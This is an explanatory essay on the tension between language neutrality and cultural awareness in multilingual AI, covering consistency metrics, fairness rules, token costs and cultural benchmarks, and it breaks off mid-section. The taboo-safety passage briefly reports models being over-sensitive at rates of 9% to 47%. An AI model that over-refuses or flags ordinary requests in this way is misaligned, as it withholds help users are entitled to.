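# Language Neutrality and Cultural Awareness as Fairness Goals for Multilingual AI

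## Two aims for AI systems that work in many languages

Multilingual AI systems are models that read and write many languages. Large commercial chatbots are an example, since the same model answers a user in Seoul in Korean and a user in Madrid in Spanish. Developers of these systems have to decide how much an answer may depend on the language of the question. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) illustrates the problem with two questions: what percentage of the human body is water, and what is the emergency number? The model should give the same percentage whether users ask in Korean, Greek or Spanish. But the emergency number depends on the country. It is 112 in Spain and 911 in the United States and Mexico, so two people who ask in Spanish may need different answers.

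The water question is universal, meaning that its right answer is the same everywhere. The emergency number question is locale-dependent, meaning that its answer depends on the locale, a place with its own laws, customs and facts. One language may span many locales. Han and colleagues note that locale-dependent knowledge still starts from a concept people share. For example, people in different locales share the idea of a number to call for help, even though the digits differ.

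Language neutrality is the aim that a system's knowledge, answers and performance should not depend on the language of the question. The aim of cultural awareness is for answers to fit the norms, facts and references of the user's cultural setting. In *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, Manea and Libovický (2025) review 33 models that process both images and text. They describe the two aims as competing and remark that researchers rarely mention this tension explicitly, but they also trace both aims to the same commitment to equality.

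Manea and Libovický illustrate neutrality with the Pythagorean theorem, which is as true in Czech as it is in Arabic. Their other example, a picture of a dog, is less straightforward. A system that labels photographs should identify the dog in every language. But they add that Western culture associates dogs with loyalty, while calling someone a dog in Chinese or Arabic might be an insult. A system that turns the photograph into a birthday greeting for a faithful friend would need to take that into account. Whether the system should respond the same way in every language therefore depends on what the user wants done with the picture.

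The conflict has stayed in the background partly because different people work on each side of it. Han and colleagues found that research on carrying knowledge across languages and research on culturally fitting answers had been largely separate. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, report the same of medical AI. One group of researchers treats any difference between answers in different languages as an error, another treats some differences as correct, and the two rarely engage with each other's assumptions.

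### How one model comes to speak many languages

A language model is a program that predicts text. During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a typical chatbot's model goes through an enormous collection of documents, predicting each word from the words before it and adjusting its internal numbers (parameters) to predict better. Nobody enters facts by hand, so the model learns an emergency number the same way it learns spelling, from documents in which those digits tend to follow certain words.

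What a model learns therefore depends on who has written what, and where. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). These figures are only a rough guide to the imbalance in training data, because they count websites rather than words, and developers filter their collections and sometimes repeat text in rarer languages to give it more weight. Researchers distinguish high-resource languages, such as English and German, which have a lot of digital text available for training, from low-resource languages, such as Zulu, which have little.

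A multilingual model can use some of what it learned in one language when it works in another, so a Zulu speaker isn't limited to what the model learned from Zulu documents. This is possible because of how the model represents text. It converts the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which recalculates them. (The version of Google's Gemma that Han and colleagues studied has 48 layers.) The numbers at a given layer are the text's internal representation at that layer. Each representation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where texts that the model processes in similar ways lie close together. Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) explain in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* that a word and its equivalents in other languages, such as "dog", "perro" and "Hund", can end up near one another in a common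 space.

A model may develop a common space for several languages, even without a dictionary, because it has a limited number of parameters and must reuse them across languages. Manea and Libovický take this hypothesis from earlier work by Dufter and Schütze. Translated texts also help, because they give the model the same content in two languages. Han and colleagues describe these texts as anchors, and also cite studies in which the common space leans heavily towards English. On that account, a model maps a question in Greek into a space shaped mostly by English text, then turns the result back into Greek towards the end of its processing.

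Models seem to carry some knowledge from one language to another. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and Meditron3, a medical model, on 4,917 patient cases in ten languages. Each model diagnosed about equally well in all ten, although most of the relevant medical literature is in English. That would be surprising if the models could draw only on documents in the language of each case. However, each of the ten languages makes up at least about 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used as a proxy for training text, so the result is not evidence about languages with a much smaller share. Ramesh and colleagues also report that low-resource languages benefit from training alongside larger ones only up to a certain number of languages, after which performance begins to dip.

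Sharing knowledge across languages helps a model answer the water question but makes the emergency number harder to get right. A model that learned the figure for body water mostly from English text can correctly give it in Greek, but it can also give "911" in Greek, which is the wrong number for someone in Greece. The sharing mechanism doesn't distinguish facts that should be the same in every language from those that should depend on local context. Cross-lingual alignment, which is any training or adjustment that brings a model's representations or answers in different languages closer together, can therefore serve one aim at the expense of the other.

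Developers can also shift the balance after pre-training. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning a multilingual model for a task in English often improves its performance on that task in languages absent from the examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with suitable responses, and it turns a program that merely continues text into one that answers questions. The examples are often English in origin. For one experiment, Han and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 6,000 English requests and responses into six other languages, which is a standard way to get multilingual training data cheaply. Translation mostly preserves the content, including whatever the English writer took for granted.

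A prompt is the text that a model receives and responds to, which can include background instructions from the developer as well as the user's question. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, usually a key of correct answers, which lets researchers compare models or compare one model across languages. The makers of many benchmarks that Manea and Libovický surveyed translated the questions from English and kept the English answers. Benchmark makers who do this treat the right answer as the same everywhere.

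### What users stand to lose

Ramesh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that an unfair language model can do. Representational harm means misrepresenting a group of people or failing to acknowledge them. Allocational harm means giving some groups less of a resource or an opportunity, which a model can do by working less well in low-resource languages. Too much uniformity tends to cause representational harm, and too much variation allocational harm. But uniformity can do more than fail to acknowledge people, as when a model gives someone the wrong emergency number.

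That case comes from Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, had annotators translate them into 12 languages, and collected the right answers for 49 locales. The questions never name a place, so the language is the only clue. One response to a question in Spanish about the national emergency number was "911", which is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. A user in Madrid has no way to tell from the reply that the answer is for another country. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date for the American constitution.

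Across the 32 models tested, American answers appeared in 50% of responses to questions in languages other than English, though the overlap between American and local answers would account for only 26%. Much of the excess is fairly mild. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one, while in 6.5% the American answer replaced the local one. Mor-Lan and colleagues also chose questions that would expose this behaviour and left out the location that a user might mention or a phone might supply. The percentages therefore show how models answer by default when given only the question, not how often people get a wrong answer in daily life.

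Variation between languages is harmful when the right answer is the same in each language but the quality of the reply differs. Health is the clearest example. According to OpenAI figures quoted in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, about 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health, and tens of millions of users ask such questions every day. The benchmark in *HealMed* (2026) consists of 1,000 medical examples in each of nine languages, and two bilingual medical experts checked every translation. On the multiple-choice and logical-inference questions, 14 models were on average 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points less accurate in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, 15.4 points less accurate in Swahili, and 28.9 points less accurate in Zulu.

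The models behind those averages differed widely. *HealMed* found that the five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six higher-resource languages. One open model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 26.8 points lower. The three models specially trained in medicine still scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower.

The best models have nearly solved the problem, but whether that helps people depends on which models they can use. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) studied Hausa, which has tens of millions of speakers in northern Nigeria and the Sahel, where many people have only intermittent internet access. They tested five small models that run offline on ordinary hardware, and one leading commercial model, on matched English and Hausa questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and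 tuberculosis. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether to stop taking the tablets. The correct answer is no, because the standard course lasts six months and stopping early is a main cause of drug resistance.

Two Hausa speakers scored the answers on a scale from 2 (correct) to −1 (actively harmful). The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the large commercial model averaged 2.00 and 1.75. The study is small, with 128 responses in all, and the second scorer, who worked blind, gave the small models a slightly higher Hausa average of 0.18. Both scorers found the same wide gap between the small models and the commercial one. Oladimeji and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the class of model available, since the commercial model could answer the same questions in Hausa.

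The scorers judged all answers, in both languages, against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. A Hausa speaker in Kano therefore needs an answer that is right for Nigeria and as good as the one an English speaker would get. Medicine often requires both. Bui and colleagues point out that drugs act on the body the same way everywhere, while guidelines on whom to screen for a disease differ between countries. Even for osteoporosis, a common and well-studied condition, American and German-speaking doctors use different tools to estimate fracture risk.

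Professionals disagree about what a model should do about this. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with each language. Uniform answers were favored by 61.2% of language technology researchers and 53.7% of medical professionals, but only 19.2% of anthropologists. Respondents had to choose between the two positions, so the survey cannot show how many would have wanted uniform answers on pharmacology but local advice on screening, which is arguably the sensible combination.

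It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of variation a system is showing. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described the same symptoms (two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea) to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The model rated the severity almost identically across languages, but it recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi. Wong attributes the difference to the model inferring a country from the language and applying that country's habits, such as the Japanese practice of seeing a clinic first. If so, the advice may suit a patient in Tokyo, but it is harder to defend for a Hindi speaker in San Francisco, who has the same symptoms and the same nearby hospital as an English-speaking neighbour.

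## Language neutrality

Someone who asks for a language-neutral system could want any of four things. Equal quality means the system works as well for a Hindi speaker as for an English speaker. Same content means a question gets an equivalent answer whichever language it is asked in. Shared representations means the model represents a sentence and its translations with nearly the same numbers. Equal cost means a given conversation costs the same in every language.

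Authors often switch between different meanings of language neutrality. Manea and Libovický define it as representing the same concepts in the same way across languages, which concerns the model's internal representations, but then describe it in terms of consistent outputs. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, start from the principle that users should get responses of similar quality in any language. The difference matters because a system can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a chatbot that gives the same advice in fluent English and barely readable Zulu is consistent in content but fails to provide similar quality.

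Conversely, a model can be equally accurate in two languages but get different questions right in each. Suppose a model answers the same ten factual questions in English and Hindi, and gets questions 1 to 5 right in English and questions 4 to 8 right in Hindi. Its accuracy is 50% in both languages, so a table of scores would show no disparity. But it gets only questions 4 and 5 right in both languages. On six of the ten questions, speakers of one language get a right answer and speakers of the other get a wrong one.

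An early measure of cross-lingual consistency divides the number of questions a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. Here that is 2 out of 8, or 25%. The measure leaves out questions 9 and 10, which the model got wrong in both languages, even though it may have given the same wrong answer in both. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, wanted to count matching wrong answers as consistent and to measure consistency separately from accuracy.

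### Measuring consistency with RankC

Their measure, RankC, needs questions with a fixed list of possible answers, translated into both languages. For each language, the researchers rank the answers by how probable the model makes them. For a question with N possible answers, P@j is the share of the top j answers in one language that are also among the top j in the other. The question's score is a weighted average of these shares:

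$$\text{consist} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{N-k}}$$

RankC for a pair of languages is the mean of this score over all questions. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so agreement on the top answer counts most.

Qi and colleagues give an example in which a model ranks three possible answers to the question "What is the original language of *The Godfather*?" In English, the model ranks Italian first, English second and Russian third. In Spanish, it ranks Italian first, Russian second and English third. The top answers match, so P@1 is 1. The top two share only one answer, so P@2 is 1/2. All three answers appear in both lists, so P@3 is 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 1/2 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. The film is in English, so the model's top answer is wrong in both languages, but the model still gets a high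 score, as Qi and colleagues intended.

On a second question, the two languages rank the top two answers in opposite order. P@1 is 0 while P@2 and P@3 are 1, so the score is only 0.33. RankC for this two-question test is the mean of the two scores, about 0.61.

With ten possible answers per question, a model that always gave the same top answer in both languages would score at least 0.63, which Qi and colleagues treat as the mark of high consistency. Random rankings would score about 0.16 with ten answers but 0.38 with four, so scores from tests with different numbers of answers aren't comparable.

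The three main models that Qi and colleagues tested in 2023 averaged between 25% and 32% consistency across 17 languages. A fivefold increase in the parameters of one model, BLOOM, raised accuracy from 21% to 26% but consistency only from 23% to 25%. Three newer open models scored higher on the same kind of factual question, at 35% to 42%, in Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*. Some of that rise may come from the choice of languages, since the later average includes only pairs with English. The newer models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to leading commercial systems.

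Inconsistency is also evidence about a model's internal representations. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Qi and colleagues found that a model's answers in two languages tended to be more consistent the more tokens the languages shared. BLOOM's answers were most consistent between Russian and Ukrainian. But when the researchers asked where David Cameron worked, the model answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian. The two versions of that question had few tokens in common.

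Qi and colleagues then altered BLOOM's parameters so that, in English, it would complete "Steve Jobs worked for" with "Microsoft". On a scale where the scores for Apple and Microsoft add up to 1, Microsoft's score rose from 0.07 to 0.88 in Spanish but only from 0.01 to 0.09 in Greek. Five other edits followed the same pattern, although two only reworded a false fact used in another edit. If the model had used one shared representation of the fact, the change should have reached Greek too. They conclude that knowledge may pass between languages mainly through shared pieces of words. However, six edits to one small, old model can't show how current models store facts.

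### Average, worst language or spread

Equal quality raises a different problem of measurement, because a model has a score for each language and a developer has to choose one model. Here are three invented models:

| Model | English | Hindi | Swahili | Average | Lowest | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 0.31 |
| B | 72 | 68 | 58 | 66 | 58 | 0.09 |
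| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Model A has the best average, and model B has the best score in its worst language. Model C has the smallest spread, measured here by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) use a coefficient of this kind in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They studied 13 model variants and found that better overall performance didn't necessarily bring more fairness across languages. But spread alone is a poor rule for choosing a model, because every user would be better off with model B than with model C, even though model C scores the same in every language.

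*How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) found that researchers usually prefer a model that does at least as well as its rivals in every language. When no model does, they tend to choose the one with the highest average score without explaining why. Choudhury and Deshpande favor the model with the highest score in its worst language. They take this rule from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off.

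They argue that choosing a multilingual model by its average performance across languages can defeat the purpose of such models. Developers accept slightly worse performance in high-resource languages so that languages with little data can have working technology at all.

Another formal argument starts from Choudhury and Deshpande's "least difference principle". If two models differ in only two languages, and model B's scores in those languages both lie between model A's, the principle ranks B higher because the gap between its scores is smaller. Combined with the rule that a model at least as good in every language is better, and some technical conditions, the principle implies that the best model is the one with the highest minimum score. The argument depends heavily on accepting the principle, which is very demanding because it ranks scores of 41 and 42 above scores of 40 and 90.

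They also argue that the rule makes sense for someone who cares only about total benefit. A sensible average would weight each language by its users and their needs, but developers may not know those weights, which also change after release. The worst case for any model is that all the weight falls on its worst language. A developer who wants the best result in the worst case should therefore choose the model with the highest minimum. The argument is less persuasive when the developer roughly knows who the users are.

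The choice of rule can change which model is chosen. On one test of labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, XLM-R averaged 72.6 and MMTE 72.3, but their lowest scores were 15.9 and 43.1. XLM-R is slightly better on average, while MMTE is far better for the worst-served language. On a test of finding names in text, XLM-R averaged 65.4 and MMTE 58.3, with lowest scores of 1.3 and 3.9. Choosing MMTE here, as the Rawlsian rule requires, lowers the average by seven points to improve results in a language in which neither model is usable. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend examining such outliers before applying any rule.

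Their version of the rule also requires fairness to languages rather than to speakers, so a language with a few thousand speakers can determine the choice for hundreds of millions of people. They defend this on practical grounds, since benchmarks measure performance on linguistic tasks and not how useful a system is to its users.

### Advice in six languages

Jain and Chopra studied the open-ended advice that people ask chatbots for, which benchmark scores reveal little about. They analysed English questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and wrote 20 typical requests, such as how to sleep better, how to invest retirement savings and how a 13-year-old can earn money from home. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the requests into Hindi, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Hebrew. Five small to medium-sized models then answered each request ten times in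 each of the six languages, producing 6,000 answers. The models were Qwen3-14B from China, Magistral from France, Sarvam-M from India and two Aya models from the Canadian company Cohere.

Another Cohere model, Command A, judged the answers, scoring each from 1 to 5 on completeness, language, factual correctness, practicality and risk, and giving an overall score. To choose the judge's set-up, Jain and Chopra had a model write answers at five intended levels of quality in four languages, then tested which set-up best recovered those levels. The best set-up showed the judge eight other answers to the same question for comparison.

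A judge like this might simply mark down text in some languages. To check, Jain and Chopra translated some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even after translation into Hindi. This is good evidence that the judge wasn't just penalizing Hindi text, although Jain and Chopra didn't repeat the check for Swahili or Hebrew.

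All five models did best in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese, and the differences between languages were statistically significant for every model. However, the test had only 20 questions, and ten answers to the same question aren't ten independent tests. Training seems to affect which languages a model handles well. Sarvam-M and Magistral derive from the same Mistral model, but Sarvam-M, which its developer adapted for India, was relatively strong in Hindi, while Magistral was relatively strong in Chinese and Portuguese. The larger Aya model had smaller gaps between languages than the smaller one.

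They also found that answers reflect the culture associated with the question's language. They translated all the answers into English and asked the judge to assign each to one of six cultures. It assigned most of them to the culture associated with the original language. The judge had no option to call an answer culturally neutral, and at least one of the supposedly neutral questions wasn't neutral, because it gave the price of a house as "75lacks", meaning 75 lakh, a South Asian way of writing 7.5 million. But a second experiment also supports the finding. Jain and Chopra translated more than 750 questions about the cultures of 29 regions and put them to Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on questions about a given country varied with the language. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered its accuracy but didn't cause comparable variation.

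This finding makes the quality result harder to interpret, because some of the measured gap may reflect the judge's preference for Western advice rather than for better advice. The check on the judge can't distinguish the two, since translating an English answer into Hindi changes the words but keeps the cultural assumptions. Ratings from Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew speakers would help, but the study relied on the model's scores.

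### Is the gap closing?

Developers often report results by language in a system card, a document describing the tests they ran on a new model. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o reports that the model narrowed the gap between English and five African languages. A table in the card also shows uneven progress across languages. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to the later GPT-4o mini, the gap between English and Hausa fell from 54 points to 35, while the gap between English and Northern Sotho grew from 53 to 57. GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in Northern Sotho, but it improved more in English.

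OpenAI tested GPT-5, released in 2025, on professional translations of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored slightly higher than the older o3 model in eight languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly lower in Arabic and four European languages. This narrowed the gap between languages slightly, partly because scores fell in some of the stronger ones.

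GPT-5 is already several releases old. In *Multilingual Q&A*, the company Interfaze reports that its own model scored 93.0% in Brazilian Portuguese and 83.9% in Yoruba on a 14-language version of MMLU. Interfaze ranks that model first, so its table is weak evidence of which model leads, but a vendor has little reason to exaggerate a nine-point gap between languages. In *HealMed*, too, leading commercial models lost only a few points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The accuracy gap is therefore closing for the best models, at least on questions with fixed answers. It remains wide for many smaller models, and tests on a dozen or so languages leave out most of the world's languages.

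Consistency across languages may not improve at the same rate. *Multilingualism is a blind spot in AI systems*, from the Dutch research institute CWI, reports that the same models took more economically progressive positions in Dutch and more centre-conservative ones in English. Smaller models were on average more consistent than larger, more advanced ones. A model can become more accurate in every language and still vary by language in how it answers political questions that have no factually correct answer.

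### The same text at different prices

Companies that sell API access to language models usually charge by the token. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, typically learns its vocabulary from text that is mostly English, so it cuts other languages into more pieces. The token premium is the ratio of tokens in a translation to tokens in the English original. *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains that at a premium of 2, the same content costs twice as much and takes up twice as much of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can handle at once.

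*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measured the premium on 2,009 sentences in Indian languages. The table shows some of its results for two OpenAI tokenizers and one from Sarvam AI, an Indian company.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
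| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI cut the premium for Hindi by two-thirds between the two tokenizers, and later used the GPT-4o tokenizer for GPT-5. The premium for Santali rose slightly. An unfamiliar script explains only part of the problem, since Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs nearly twice as many tokens as English for the same text.

Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer service chatbot handling 100,000 conversations a month on GPT-4o would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 89,000 in Hindi and 284,000 in Odia. These figures assume a particular conversation length and the same premium for support chats as for the test sentences. The choice of model affects the cost even more than the language does. The same service in Odia would cost about 5,100 rupees on Sarvam's model, far less than English on GPT-4o, though the estimate doesn't cover answer quality.

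The premium also affects high-resource languages. Serval (2026) found in *The Invisible Language Tax* that French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English on seven current tokenizers, including 45% more on the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Chinese ranged from 5% fewer tokens than English to 40% more. The price gap can widen in long conversations because some companies charge a higher rate above a certain length. In one simulation using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro prices, a French conversation reached the higher rate at turn 29 and an English one at turn 41. Between those turns, French cost 2.8 times as much as English.

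Developers can reduce the premium by changing the tokenizer's training text. When Serval trained small tokenizers on English and French, raising the share of French from zero to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Adding more French helped French little and increased the number of tokens English needed, until English had the premium instead. A ratio can therefore reach equality because one language gets worse, as with the equally poor model C.

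### Removing everything language-specific

Manea and Libovický mention an extreme form of neutrality that would remove everything specific to a language from the model. The question "What is the emergency number?" would then have the same representation in Greek as in Korean. Because the model computes its answer from the representation, it would have to give both users the same number. The representation also wouldn't indicate which language to reply in.

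Such a model could still give the right answer to someone who asked for the emergency number in Greece, because naming the country changes the question's content and not just its language. The extreme version therefore rules out localization only when language is the only clue. That is still a serious loss, since many people won't think to name their country.

In practice, researchers aim for cross-lingual alignment, which is less strict than language neutrality because the model doesn't have to discard every trace of the language. Manea and Libovický distinguish a strong form, which matches each concept to its closest counterpart in another language, from a weak form, which requires only that fine-tuning in one language can improve performance in others.

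The demand for the same content across languages also needs a limit. Qi, Wang and colleagues, who compare methods for making models more consistent, give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal. The usual answer would be yes in English and no in Japanese, so RankC would give a low score to a model that answered both correctly.

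## Cultural awareness

Cultural awareness combines three abilities: recalling facts about a culture, identifying which culture's facts apply, and adapting values, tone or advice. A model can have one of these without the others. To give good advice on tipping to someone eating in Japan, a model has to recall that diners there don't usually tip, identify that the person is eating in Japan, and phrase the advice to suit that person.

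### Knowing, choosing and adapting

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) report in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that GPT-4o answered "green" to a question about pumpkins in Japan, but "orange" to a question in Japanese that didn't name the country. The model had learned this fact about Japan but failed to take Japan as the context for the second question.

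Units of measurement are a simple test of that choice. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations containing clues to the user's country, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac. The user showed the model a picture and asked, for instance, what the temperature was. A French user would need the answer in Celsius and an American in Fahrenheit. When asked to name the user's country, the best models could do so about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but they used the right units less often. When Miao and colleagues told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best ones chose the right units about as reliably as they identified the country, though smaller models still lagged.

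A similar gap appears in translation. In one example from *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model picked the correct meaning of a culturally specific term from a list but then mistranslated it. Asking models to explain such terms before translating them improved the results.

Adapting advice is harder than choosing a unit, because the user may not realize that a cultural norm applies. For example, someone might ask for help choosing a clock for a Chinese colleague without knowing that many Chinese people associate the gift with death. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B could recognize a taboo when asked about it directly, yet violate it when an English question raised it indirectly. Making models more cautious wouldn't solve this, since every model in the study was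 also over-sensitive, at rates from 9% to 47%.

Even with the right cultural frame, a model can still lack the facts. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, asked GPT-4 for the most famous basketball player in Azerbaijan. The question named the country, so the model didn't have to choose a frame, but it answered "Ruslan Cfrov", who doesn't exist.

A good score on one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others. Mor-Lan and colleagues test factual knowledge with questions about emergency numbers and constitutions, and they describe values and moral norms as a distinct dimension that they didn't evaluate.

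### Stand-ins for culture

*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 papers on the subject and found that none explicitly defined culture. Because culture can't be measured directly, the papers used proxies. Some proxies identify a group of people, for example by country, language or religion. Others identify a topic on which groups differ, such as food or values. A study of Indonesian festivals uses both kinds, with Indonesia identifying the group and festivals as the topic.

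Region and language were the most common ways to identify a group. Of the 90 papers, 37 used region, 35 used language and 17 used both. Countries are convenient because surveys and laws follow borders, but a national average hides differences of region, class, religion and caste, and everyone belongs to several such groups. Grouping by language combines countries that may differ culturally. South and North Koreans share a language, but in Myung and colleagues' test, GPT-4's scores on questions about everyday life in the two countries differed by 32 percentage points.

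Food is easy to ask about, and the answers are fairly easy to check. But a model can memorize a country's national dishes without learning how people there speak to their grandparents. Adilazuarda and colleagues found no studies of kinship, time or quantity, although all three vary between cultures. Miao and colleagues have since tested models on time and quantity by checking whether their use of words like "evening" and "few" changes with the user's country.

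Survey answers come closer to what people think, but surveys use fixed questions, and researchers usually reduce the answers to one average per country. Surveys also record what people believe but not why. Anthropologists call an outsider's report of what a group does a "thin description" and a report that includes the members' own explanations a "thick description". Hindi pronouns illustrate the difference, because the right choice depends heavily on the social situation. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT had learned only a simplistic version of these conventions.

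They also expect thin descriptions to dominate what models learn about cultures with little presence online, since outsiders write much of the available text.

### Building a test of everyday knowledge

Myung and colleagues built BLEnD to test everyday knowledge that people rarely write down. They recruited at least two native annotators from each of 16 countries and regions, and collected 10 to 15 questions from them in each of six categories, including food, family and work. They then removed duplicates and questions that applied to only one place. This left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" The researchers inserted the name of each place and had native speakers translate the questions, producing 15,000 short-answer questions in 13 languages.

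Five people from each place answered every question, giving up to three answers each. Almost all had spent more than half their lives there. If someone didn't know the answer, the researchers discarded that response and collected another. Local reviewers removed answers based on misunderstandings and grouped different wordings of the same answer. The answer key lists every remaining answer and how many people gave it. A model's reply counts as correct if it matches any listed answer.

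On average, 3.16 of the five annotators (63%) gave the most popular answer to a question. People from the same place often disagree about ordinary life, and the short-answer test allows for this by accepting minority answers. The multiple-choice version, however, counts only the most popular answer as correct, takes the wrong options from other countries' answers, and leaves out questions to which every annotator gave a different answer. A model could get full marks without representing any variation within a country.

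The 16 models that Myung and colleagues tested on BLEnD in 2024 averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. These models are now old, but researchers still use the test. Its shared question templates let researchers compare countries, but they sometimes ask people about customs they don't have. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) point out that BLEnD asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

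### Everyday norms in 90 societies

An earlier study found that language models estimated everyday American norms more accurately than most of the Americans who took part. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked whether models can also accurately estimate how norms differ between societies.

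The benchmark was a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, would be in each of 10 situations. This gives 150 scenarios, with ratings from −2.5 to 2.5. The researchers named a society and asked a model to estimate the average rating there, repeating each request five times. They tested GPT-5 first, then registered their predictions before testing three newer models.

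The study measured errors in the spread of a model's estimates across societies and in their pattern. Suppose the average ratings of a behaviour in three societies are −1, 0 and 1. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and 0.5 has the societies in the right order but only half the spread. One that estimates 1, −1 and 0 has the right spread but puts the societies in the wrong order. Eriksson and colleagues measured spread by dividing the standard deviation of the model's estimates by that of the survey averages. They measured pattern by the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. The table gives averages over the 150 scenarios.

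| Model | Spread relative to survey | Correlation with survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All four models understated the differences between societies by more than half compared with the survey, and they were poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. One possible reason is that people write more explicitly about differences in what counts as vulgar, so those differences appear more often in training text.

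The survey wasn't nationally representative. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, so the models might have been right about the general population and wrong only about the sample. Eriksson and colleagues checked this in 54 societies with enough student participants. GPT-5's correlation with the survey was 0.28 in those societies and rose only to 0.30 when they asked it specifically about university students, so the mismatch between the sample and the population explains little of the error.

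Asking in the local language helped somewhat. In a smaller test with 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in spread. But in a further check with four societies, the extra variation matched real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are especially well suited to comparison because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

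### Naming a culture or switching language

Developers can supply the cultural frame by naming a country in the model's background instructions. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested how far this shifts a model's values. It used a 24-question survey based on the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who described national cultures with scores on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Eight models answered the survey 50 times for each of six countries, and 50 times with no country named. Luther and Brown then added up the differences between each model's six scores and the country's.

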